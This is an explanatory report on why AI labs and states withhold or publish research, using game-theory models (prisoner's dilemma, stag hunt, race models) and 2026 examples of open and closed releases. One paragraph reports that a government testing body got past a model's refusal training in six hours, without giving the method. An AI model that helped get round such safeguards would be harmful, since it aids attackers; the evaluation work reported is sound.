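# Withholding AI Research When Rivals Publish: The Collective Action Problem

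## What withholding AI research means, and why one lab may hesitate to do it alone

Publication restraint means withholding AI research, delaying it, or publishing it with details left out, because of the harm it could do. The research may be a paper, a method, code or model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. Both laboratories and governments can practise restraint, and both face the same difficulty when their rivals publish.

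Suppose a lab's researchers find a training method that makes a language model much better at spotting flaws in software. Defenders could use the method to repair their programs, and attackers could use it to break into them. The researchers believe a rival lab is working along the same lines and will publish the method in about six months. If they are right, withholding the method would keep it from attackers for only those six months, and the rival would get the credit the lab could have had by publishing first. The benefits of the delay would go mostly to people outside the lab.

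In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) list reasons to doubt that restricted release works. One is that another group will probably develop and release a technology anyway if the motive to develop it is strong enough. They also give the counterargument that a delay can matter a good deal if defenders use it to prepare, as they commonly do in computer security.

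A similar case occurred in April 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was keeping a model called Mythos from the public. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, then released GPT-5.5, which according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) appeared to be nearly as capable of carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a way round those refusals in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had since dealt with the problem, but the Institute could not properly test the final version. The parallel with research is imperfect, because both firms were controlling access to a running model and neither gave outsiders the means to build one. OpenAI could still tighten its safeguards after release, which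 a lab cannot do once it has published a method.

### What a lab can hold back

A piece of research has several parts, and a lab can release some of them without the others:

- The existence of a result. The bare news that something works tells competitors which line of research deserves their money.
- The method, described fully enough for a skilled team to repeat the work.
- The code, which saves that team the labour of rebuilding the method and the mistakes it would make on the way.
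- The data, or the recipe for collecting and filtering it.
- The weights, which hand over the capability itself to anyone with enough computing power, including people who could not follow the paper.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is an example of a partial release. OpenAI announced the model and its exam scores but withheld its architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It did disclose that it had predicted the model's final loss, a measure of prediction error, from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and it gave the general form of the equation. It also released the code of its evaluation software. A competitor could learn that such forecasts were feasible without learning how to build GPT-4.

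DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, disclosed far more in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its researchers detailed the architecture, including its equations, named the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), and explained how they trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding before merging them into one. They also posted the weights for download.

Even open developers tend to withhold their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes "open weights" from "open source". "Open weights" means that anyone can download and run the trained model, while "open source" means that the developer also supplies the training data and code, as the research institute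 Ai2 does with its OLMo models.

A lab can also publish in full after a delay, or share the method immediately but only with a few people who defend computer networks. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that even in 2019 few researchers or labs routinely published enough for a straightforward replication, so restraint has always been a matter of degree. A lab can release withheld work at any time, but as *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out, withdrawing weights after release has no practical effect because copies remain online.

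### Misuse, rivals and trade secrets

Restraint against misuse means withholding a result to keep it from anyone who would do harm with it, and it fails once anyone publishes the result. Restraint against a rival means withholding a result to keep a competing firm or state behind. If the rival makes the same discovery and tells nobody, restraint against the rival has failed, but restraint against misuse has held because attackers still lack the method. The aim also affects whom a lab can share with. A lab worried only about criminals could share the method in confidence with a careful competitor, but a lab trying to keep that competitor behind must not.

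Writers on AI policy often worry about both competition and misuse. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argued that it is bad for the United States if China has the better models, and that Chinese companies' habit of releasing weights risks spreading dangerous capabilities to non-state actors. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, the risk from non-state actors would shrink, but the worry about China's lead would remain. People often claim that Chinese competition makes restraint futile, but they likewise need to specify which kind of restraint they mean.

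Ordinary commercial secrecy protects revenue, and firms apply it even to harmless research results. From outside, it looks the same as either kind of restraint, because in each case no paper appears. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for withholding details, but did not say which reason applied to which omission. The same ambiguity can arise when labs restrict what others publish. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish about their models. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to concern for trade secrets.

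Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for publication decisions partly to stop labs from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Even when a lab withholds research out of real concern about misuse, a rival that believes the lab is acting out of self-interest has little reason to withhold its own work.

### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is the value of an outcome to one party, counting everything the party cares about. In an example with invented numbers, two labs both hold the dangerous method. A lab that publishes alone gets credit worth 3. If both publish, they share the attention and each gets 1. If either publishes, attacks follow that lower each lab's payoff by 2. A lab that publishes alone therefore ends with 1 and its silent rival with −2. If both publish,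 each ends with −1, and if neither does, each has 0.

A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a party a higher payoff than its alternatives whatever the others do. With these payoffs, publishing is dominant because a lab that publishes gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival withholds, and −1 instead of −2 if its rival publishes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this example is for both labs to publish.

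If both labs had kept silent, each would have ended up with 0 instead of −1. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had acted together. Defection here means publishing a result that the other parties are withholding.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision. The two labs' payoffs leave out, for example, the losses of a hospital whose network the attackers break into. If the law made every lab that publishes pay 4 towards such losses, withholding would become the dominant strategy, because each lab would do better by withholding whatever the other lab did. The result also depends on how much harm the labs themselves suffer. If the attacks cost each lab 4 instead of 2, and there were no such law, each lab would prefer to withhold as long as it expected the other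 to do the same.

### The open norm and the turn of 2023

Machine learning had a strong custom of open publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite researchers' protests against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that charged for access, and the growing number of leading conferences that asked authors for their code and datasets. OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, went against this custom and divided the field.

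Google was among the most prolific publishers of AI research. Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, ran his department like a university, and its staff published nearly 500 studies from 2019 on, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Dean told his staff to hold off on sharing their work. Under the new policy, they could publish only after Google had had a chance to build their findings into its products. The policy came partly from concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

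When OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed little about how it had built the model. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, told an interviewer that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely. He argued on safety grounds that if AI will eventually be extremely powerful, giving it away makes no sense. But competition with Google also gave OpenAI a reason to withhold its research.

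Google later tightened its controls. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* reports that former researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said in 2025 that it was most reluctant to share papers whose innovations competitors could exploit, or which made Google's Gemini models look bad beside others. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, drawing on the Financial Times, adds that the company put a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic. One current researcher could not imagine it releasing the 2017 Transformer paper today, in which Google researchers introduced the design behind the GPT models.

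Much of this comes from unnamed employees who spoke to newspapers, but their accounts agree, and competition is the main motive in Google's case. The episode is therefore weak evidence that labs will put themselves at a disadvantage to prevent misuse. Google withheld papers because it expected to gain, and a lab that gains from secrecy has reason to withhold research whether or not its rivals do the same.

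### Who publishes what in late 2026

The leading American labs now keep their strongest models closed. Customers use an API to send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Several Chinese labs let anyone download their best model. But most of the American companies also release weights for some other model, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were keeping their top products closed in July 2026.

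| Lab | Strongest models | Models with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | closed | gpt-oss |
| Anthropic (US) | closed | none |
| Google (US) | closed | Gemma 4 |
| Meta (US) | closed | Muse Spark Open, Muse Glimmer |
| DeepSeek (China) | open weights | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | open weights | Kimi K3 |
| Z.ai (China) | open weights | GLM-5.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | closed as of July 2026 | Qwen3.5 |

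Meta has moved both away from open models and back toward them. It built its reputation on the open Llama models, then changed course in April 2026 with Muse Spark. In August it released the smaller Muse Glimmer, which its developer site describes as an open-weight model for agents that run on the user's own machine. On 15 October it opened the weights of a version of Muse Spark, three days after unveiling two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse Spark Open is the most capable American model of its kind.

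Publishing methods is separate from releasing model weights, and labs differ on both. DeepSeek does both. OpenAI and Anthropic release neither the weights of their flagship models nor enough detail for another lab to rebuild them. Google researchers still publish papers, subject to company review. Chinese companies have commonly been open about architectures as well as weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) attributes this to their position behind the leaders, where they gave up revenue in exchange for trust, brand recognition and users around the world.

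Mozilla's ranking of 1 September 2026 fits that explanation, with closed models in the top four places and open ones in the next four. So does Meta's decision to open Muse Spark while keeping Wonder closed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that an open model can perform nearly as well as the best models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and, at its release, came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Lambert reports that its licence requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement above a revenue threshold of 20 million dollars. This condition can protect Moonshot's income, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights.

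The Chinese government has not settled how open it wants its labs to be. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted in August that Xi Jinping had called for both openness and keeping AI secure and controllable in the same speech. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of certain models, including their weights and source code. This requirement would apply to models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), research already in the public domain would stay exempt, and exports involving open-source AI would get easier treatment, such as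 automatic licences.

The Commerce Ministry justified the plan by citing the risk that non-state actors would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk points out that Beijing has in recent years used the same list for technologies that give it leverage over other countries, so the proposal may be meant both to prevent misuse and to keep the technology from rivals. On 20 November, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of the controls as still unsettled, though exporters already had to register any export of the listed technologies with the ministry.

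## What a single lab gains and loses by publishing

Withholding a result doesn't prevent harm that would have happened anyway. The lab in the earlier example has found a way to make language models much better at spotting flaws in software. Suppose attackers with the method would do $10 million of damage a month. If a rival is going to publish in six months, withholding the method prevents $60 million of damage, however long the attacks go on afterwards. If there is a one-in-four chance that the attackers already have the method, the expected damage prevented falls to $45 million. It rises if software companies use the six months to repair their programs, because later attacks then do less damage too.

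Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing alternatives already pose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says specialists broadly agree that it is the right measure for openness in AI. The report also warns that many small increases in risk can eventually lead to the release of something unacceptably dangerous, so developers or regulators should first decide how much risk is tolerable. A series of papers, each adding a little to the last, could have the same result.

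### What decides whether publication helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that affect whether published AI research is more useful to attackers or defenders. One is counterfactual possession, their term for whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, for instance by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Another is whether attackers can use what they read, since some papers contain everything needed for an attack and others are useless without a large further investment.

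The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but not to have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and the range depends on what the lab releases. An original insight is most useful to capable groups that could not quite have reached it alone, while code and weights are more useful to weaker groups.

Defenders also differ in what they already know and can use, but they need a remedy too, and an easy way to distribute it. Software flaws are a favourable case because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can install automatically over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

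Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the case of locks, where a weakness is hard to fix once it is known. Criminals have used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, without counting the scientific and economic benefits of publishing. The method for finding software flaws is more hopeful than synthetic speech, because defenders can repair the flaws it finds.

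*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a formula for how much releasing model weights adds to the capability a group would have had anyway. Without the release, the group might still get the same capability through a substitute, such as theft, independent discovery or a rival's release. If it finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the weights today therefore raises the group's expected capability t years from now by q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the capability is to the group.

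In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and q is 1 for both. Release adds about 0.82 to the attackers' expected capability after a year and 0.22 to the defenders', so withholding mainly limits attackers. If the rates were reversed, it would mainly limit defenders. The formula also works for a research paper if a substitute means another way of learning the method. The rates are invented, and measuring how long real substitutes take to find is a separate problem.

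Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set aside the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Their advice guards against a self-fulfilling prediction. If three labs have the same result and each publishes because it expects the others to, all three publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

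Asking whether silence would be a good rule for every lab is more useful to a profession writing its rules than to a lab that has to decide before any rules exist. If its rivals publish, the lab's silence doesn't prevent more harm just because it would have been a good rule, and the lab still gives up the benefits of publishing.

### What the lab gains and what it gives its rivals

A lab that withholds its research gives up the private benefits of publishing. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, observes that open labs can recruit more easily because researchers like to build their reputations by publishing. Publishing also brings prestige and lets managers compare their lab's research with outside standards. And because copying takes time, a lab can profit from an idea for a while after publishing it.

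Outsiders may also improve what a lab releases. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that research activity among people working on language models rose significantly after Meta released LLaMA. But rivals can use both the release and the improvements.

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, weigh these effects in a game between labs, or countries, that each choose whether to open an AI model or keep it closed. The game has four parts:

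- Each lab i has a position dᵢ, which is the scientific progress it makes without any help from openness.
- A lab that opens gains δᵢ from outside contributions, a better reputation and easier recruitment.
- Its opening also moves each rival j forward by Δᵢⱼ.
- Its payoff is its final position minus that of its best rival, so a lab in front has a positive payoff and every lab behind it has a negative one.

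Writing aᵢ = 1 if lab i opens and aᵢ = 0 if it stays closed, its final position is

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

where the sum runs over its rivals. Its payoff is μᵢ minus the largest μⱼ among them. Opening pays when δᵢ is greater than the rise it causes in the best rival's position. The best rival may be a different lab afterwards, so the comparison is between the highest rival position before and the highest after, whichever lab holds it.

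Suppose three labs stand at 10, 7 and 6, and none of them publishes. If the leader published, it would gain 1 and each rival would gain 2. If the last lab published, it would gain 1.5 and each rival would gain 0.5.

| | All closed | Only the leader opens | Only the last lab opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's position | 10 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Second lab's position | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Last lab's position | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
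| Leader's lead over its best rival | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Last lab's deficit to the leader | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The leader withholds its research because publishing would give every rival more than the leader gains, cutting its lead from 3 to 2. The last lab publishes because it gains more than any rival does, which cuts its deficit from 4 to 3. Neither choice depends on what the other labs do. When the last lab publishes, the other labs lose nothing by their own measure, since the leader is still 3 ahead and the second lab still 3 behind.

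Mladenovic and colleagues also consider partial opening, which can be a lab's best choice. Suppose full opening by the leader would bring it 1, the second lab 0.5 and the last lab 3, and that partial opening would bring each lab the same fraction of its gain. As the leader opens, its lead over the second lab grows at first. At 40 per cent, the last lab catches up with the second, and any further opening shrinks the leader's lead, so the leader does best to stop there, with a lead of 3.2. A lab that publishes a paper without the code may be making a similar calculation.

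### Why labs that are behind tend to defect

Mladenovic and colleagues reason that if every lab is closed, a weak lab is the most likely to open up, because its release would teach the leaders little but still bring it outside help and reputation. By the same reasoning, when labs are withholding research, those that are behind would tend to be the ones that defect by publishing.

The prediction depends on the leaders learning little. If opening its model gave each rival 2 instead of 0.5, the last lab's deficit would grow from 4 to 4.5, and it would stay closed. Assuming that leaders learn little is reasonable for a whole model, because the leader already has a better one, but it is less safe for a research paper. A lab that trails overall can still discover a method that nobody else has, and a leader with more computing power might make better use of it. So the prediction applies to publishing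 when the leader already knows most of what is in the paper, though even then attackers may know none of it.

Habibi's data fit the prediction for models. Among major releases, a developer whose model scored 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the best existing open model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. This is a correlation, and it measures the lead over open models only. Large technology companies were also about 20 per cent more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers, other things being equal. Habibi's explanation is that a company with many products can use the improvements outsiders make.

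A firm's position does not settle the matter by itself. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study an established developer that sells its model to a company building an application, and expects a competitor to arrive later. Greater openness helps the customer adapt the model, but it also makes switching to the competitor easier. What matters is how much the customer learns that is useful only with the developer's model:

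- If it learns little, the developer expects to lose it anyway, so it opens fully and charges a high fee while it can.
- If it learns more, the developer can keep it by restricting openness.
- If it learns a great deal, its experience ties it to the model, and the developer can afford to be more open again.

An established developer may release its models openly either because its hold on customers is weak or because it is strong. This applies to research papers only where they help customers adapt a model.

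The game also rests on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that labs care only about their lead, as they would if the winner took everything. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that speed is in their interest. If the leader in the example minded its best rival's progress only 40 per cent as much as it valued its own, it would gain 1 and lose 0.8 by opening, so it would open.

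The other assumption is that every lab knows how much it and its rivals would gain. Suppose a leader would gain 1 from opening and thought its rivals equally likely to gain 0.5 or 2. It would expect them to gain 1.25 on average, so it would stay closed, even though opening would lengthen its lead if they gained only 0.5. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest that public commitments might change what labs do under such uncertainty, but leave this to later work.

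### When the harm falls on others

Mladenovic and colleagues measure the benefit to society as total scientific progress, the sum of the labs' positions, without subtracting anything for misuse. On that measure, society loses when the leader stays silent. If the leader had opened, it would have added 1 to its own position and 2 to each rival's, for a total of 5, compared with 2.5 for the last lab's opening.

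Now suppose that the last lab's release lets attackers do extra damage worth 8 in the same units. Society ends up 5.5 worse off, but the lab can still gain because most of the damage falls on outsiders. Commey represents a private lab's aim as its profit minus a share χ of the harm. If we apply this to the lab's payoff here and set χ at 5 per cent, the damage lowers that payoff by 0.4, and opening still leaves the lab 0.6 better off. It would stay closed only if it bore more than an eighth of the harm.

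Even its own share of the harm may not deter a lab that cares only about the gap between labs. If the attacks set every lab back by 0.4, the last lab's deficit is still 3. A law that made only the publisher pay would avoid this, because the payment would widen the publisher's deficit.

The leader would withhold its research even without the risk of misuse, which only gives it another reason to do so. It therefore loses no payoff by withholding to prevent misuse, while the last lab loses a full unit. A leader that urges every lab to withhold is asking its rivals for a sacrifice that it does not have to make.

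Labs can also withhold too much. Commey points out that controlled access to a model brings in subscriptions and usage data and makes customers dependent on the lab, whether or not it keeps anyone safe. A lab that weighs these benefits but ignores what defenders lose when access is restricted may restrict its model more than is good for society.

Restricting a model is more dangerous when a hostile state already has an equivalent one, because it denies defenders a tool without reducing that state's capability. In Commey's analysis, restriction is then worthwhile only if the misuse by others and the lasting damage it prevents outweigh the protection and other benefits it gives up. The same comparison applies to a research method that a hostile state has already discovered.

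### How openness changes the race

Bostrom argues that openness about source code and scientific ideas could also make the race to build advanced AI closer. If every lab has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. A leader that paused for six months to build and test a way of controlling its system might then lose its lead. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

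The three labs show how this could happen. If each advances by 1 unit a month, the leader can stop work for three months before the second lab catches up. If the leader opens its own model, it can stop for only two. If the last lab opens its model instead, the leader still has three months, but then both rivals catch up at the same time.

Bostrom is mainly concerned with losing control of extremely capable AI, and secondarily with misuse. His argument applies directly to published research, but less strongly to ideas published long before AI becomes dangerous. Those ideas would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little harm. He also sees an advantage in a lasting commitment to share, because labs that expect to benefit from AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety.

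In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jessicata (2024) argues informally that open models weaken the race between firms by reducing what they can charge for closed models. If a closed model is worth 5 dollars a day to a customer and the best free one is worth 3, the firm can charge at most 2. If the free model improves to 4, the firm can charge only 1, so it has less to gain from training a closed model at all.

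The incentive to improve an existing model is harder to weaken. Upgrading a model's value from 5 to 7 lets the firm charge 2 more, whether the free model is worth 3 or 4. The gain shrinks only if the free model is better than the firm's existing one. If the free model is worth 6, for example, the upgrade earns only 1. Unlike a free model, a published method does not compete for customers itself, but it makes competing models cheaper to build. That can bring more firms into the race and eventually reduce the leader's profits.

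Governments may respond differently, because they also compete for military and economic power. A government that believes it is too far behind to catch up might spend its money on something else. If an open model or a published method then brings its researchers close to the frontier, the government may decide it can catch up and start to invest heavily. Lower profits would matter less to it than to a firm. Openness could therefore intensify competition between governments while weakening it between firms.

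Secrecy can also give states a reason to race. The Effective Altruism Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if the loser can soon steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less harmful, so better security raises the stakes. Withholding research could do the same if it made the winner's lead last longer. For a state that is far behind, the difficulty of catching up probably matters most, so openness is more likely to draw it into the race. A state near the front has already done much of that work, so secrecy may give it more reason to race by making winning more valuable.

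## Two rivals: prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two labs have each found the method for spotting software flaws, and each must decide whether to publish without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs for one lab, and the other lab faces the same ones.

| This lab's choice | The other lab withholds | The other lab publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 4 | 0 |
| Publish | 5 or 3 | 2 |

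If neither lab publishes, attackers don't get the method and each lab gets a payoff of 4. If both publish, attackers get the method and the labs share the credit, so each gets 2. A lab that withholds alone gets 0, because the attacks happen anyway and the other lab takes the credit. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the payoff from publishing alone.

If a lab gets 5 by publishing while the other withholds, the two labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by publishing whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the other withholds and 2 instead of 0 if the other publishes. Both therefore publish and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by withholding. Trust doesn't help, because even a lab that was certain its rival would withhold would publish.

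If the payoff for publishing while the other lab withholds is 3, the labs are in a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Each lab does better by withholding if the other withholds (4 rather than 3) and by publishing if the other publishes (2 rather than 0). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both labs withhold and one in which both publish.

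A lab in the stag hunt has to judge how likely its rival is to withhold. If that probability is p, withholding brings 4p on average and publishing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Withholding is therefore at least as good as publishing when p is at least 2/3. A lab that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to withhold expects 2.4 from withholding and 2.6 from publishing, so it publishes, even though it would prefer that both labs withhold.

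Changing one payoff from 5 to 3 thus turns a problem of incentives into a problem of trust. The switch happens at 4, but just below that a lab still needs a lot of trust that its rival will withhold. At 3.5, for example, it has to be 80 per cent sure.

### What makes publishing alone more or less attractive

Credit, recruitment and outside help raise the payoff from publishing alone, while damage to the lab lowers it. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, the attacks that follow any publication lower each lab's payoff by 2 more than the table assumes. Publishing alone then brings 3, publishing together brings 0 and withholding alone brings −2. The game is then a stag hunt, and the required probability is again 2/3.

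If the extra damage is 5, a lab needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will withhold for withholding to be the better choice. But however large the damage, a lab that is certain its rival will publish does better by publishing too, because the attacks will happen anyway and it can share the credit. A penalty that applies only to labs that publish, like the one in the law described earlier, can make withholding better even then.

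The payoffs may also differ between labs. Suppose a leading lab would get 3 from publishing alone and a trailing lab would get 5. The trailing lab publishes regardless of what the leader does. If the leader foresees this, it publishes too and gets 2 instead of 0. The leader's willingness to cooperate makes no difference unless someone changes the trailing lab's incentives.

### Why the table does not fit restraint against a rival

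The table assumes that both labs would rather both stay silent than both publish. When a lab withholds research to keep its rival behind, the two have no such common interest. Return to the labs that care only about the gap between them, this time with just the leader at 10 and one follower at 7. The leader would still gain 1 by publishing and give its rival 2, and the follower, like the last lab before, would gain 1.5 and give its rival 0.5. The leader's lead is then:

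| | Follower withholds | Follower publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader withholds | 3 | 2 |
| Leader publishes | 2 | 1 |

As before, the leader withholds and the follower publishes, whatever the other does. Neither has to trust the other, and an agreement to withhold would help only the leader. A government that wants to keep a discovery from a rival state may likewise prefer secrecy even if the rival publishes everything.

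Many labs have both aims. If a leader fears misuse, publishing has the further drawback of helping its rival catch up, so the leader's payoff from publishing alone may be below 4 while its rival's is above 4. The rest of this section covers parties that share a danger, such as misuse.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Most formal work on AI rivalry is about whether competitors will develop their systems carefully, not whether they will publish. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team wants to finish first and may skimp on safety to do so. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Teams knowing more about each other can also make it more likely.

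Enmity has a similar effect on publishing. A lab that particularly dislikes losing to its rival might value being the only one to withhold at −2 instead of 0. In the stag hunt, it would then have to be 80 per cent sure that the rival would withhold before withholding itself. A lab may also have more reason to publish quickly if it learns that its rival has just found the same method.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would help companies avoid such a race. All three worked at OpenAI. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable investment in responsible development, which includes being willing to delay a release. They identify five factors that make it more likely. Applied to the stag hunt over publication, with one payoff changed by 1 each time, the factors have these effects:

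| Factor | Change in the stag hunt | How sure a lab must be that its rival will withhold |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The lab becomes more confident in its rival | 2/3, as before |
| Shared upside | Both withholding brings 5 instead of 4 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Withholding alone brings 1 instead of 0 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Publishing alone brings 2 instead of 3 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Both publishing brings 1 instead of 2 | 1/2 |

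The prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve than the stag hunt. Reassurance may be enough to get both labs to withhold in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change. When its rival withholds, a lab gets 4 for withholding and 5 for publishing. Only a greater shared upside or a lower advantage can narrow that gap and make the lab prefer to withhold, because low exposure and shared downside affect payoffs only when the rival publishes.

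Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that customers, courts and regulators penalise companies for unsafe products. An industry's own rules can also help. In the United States, the nuclear power industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with sanctions.

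Customers can do less to discourage the publication of research, because a paper is not a product they can refuse to buy. Courts and regulators could still penalize companies that publish. Employees may matter too, since Askell and colleagues expect people who care about the effects of their work to push a company to act responsibly. In the table, employees' concern would lower the payoff from publishing.

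Companies' beliefs can matter as much as the payoffs. They may think their interests conflict more than they do, or focus on beating each other when both would gain from cooperating. Correcting such mistakes can make cooperation possible without any new law. Trust and distrust also tend to reinforce themselves, because a company that is shown either one has a reason to respond in kind.

### When states would pause out of self-interest

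Game theorists have disagreed about whether states racing to build advanced AI are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the answer depends on how bad the states think losing control of AI would be. In its model, two states could build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once whether to race or to pause and make its work as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to.

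A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If the winner takes all, the loser gets 0. If a state that raced wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which lowers both states' payoffs by C. A state that paused poses no such risk if it wins. The researchers estimated the 15 per cent from surveys of experts.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give the following thresholds for C:

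| Conditions | C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, with twice the uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, and both pause if they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. Between these values they are in a stag hunt. At C = 2, a state should pause if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will, and at C = 3, if it is at least 48 per cent sure.

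When the states are unequal, the leader can also pause while the other races. The leader will probably win anyway, so it has little to gain from taking risks, while the trailing state sees a chance to overtake. This resembles the earlier finding that trailing labs are more likely to publish.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than critics assume. Their evidence is growing concern about AI, as shown by open letters, opinion polls, international summits and new government safety institutes. This evidence is weak, because a government can worry about AI and still value winning more. Two of the researchers hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that cannot respond once the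 other has chosen.

The lower threshold also applies to publication. If two labs both fear misuse enough, each may withhold as long as it expects the other to. The upper threshold does not apply when both labs have the same result, because withholding a method that a rival publishes does not prevent its misuse. In the model, by contrast, a state that pauses while an equal rival races cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the pausing state might still win.

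### When firms would slow down without being forced

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Unlike the states in the previous model, their firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other.

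The model works as follows:

- Each firm advances at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1.
- When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good.
- A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

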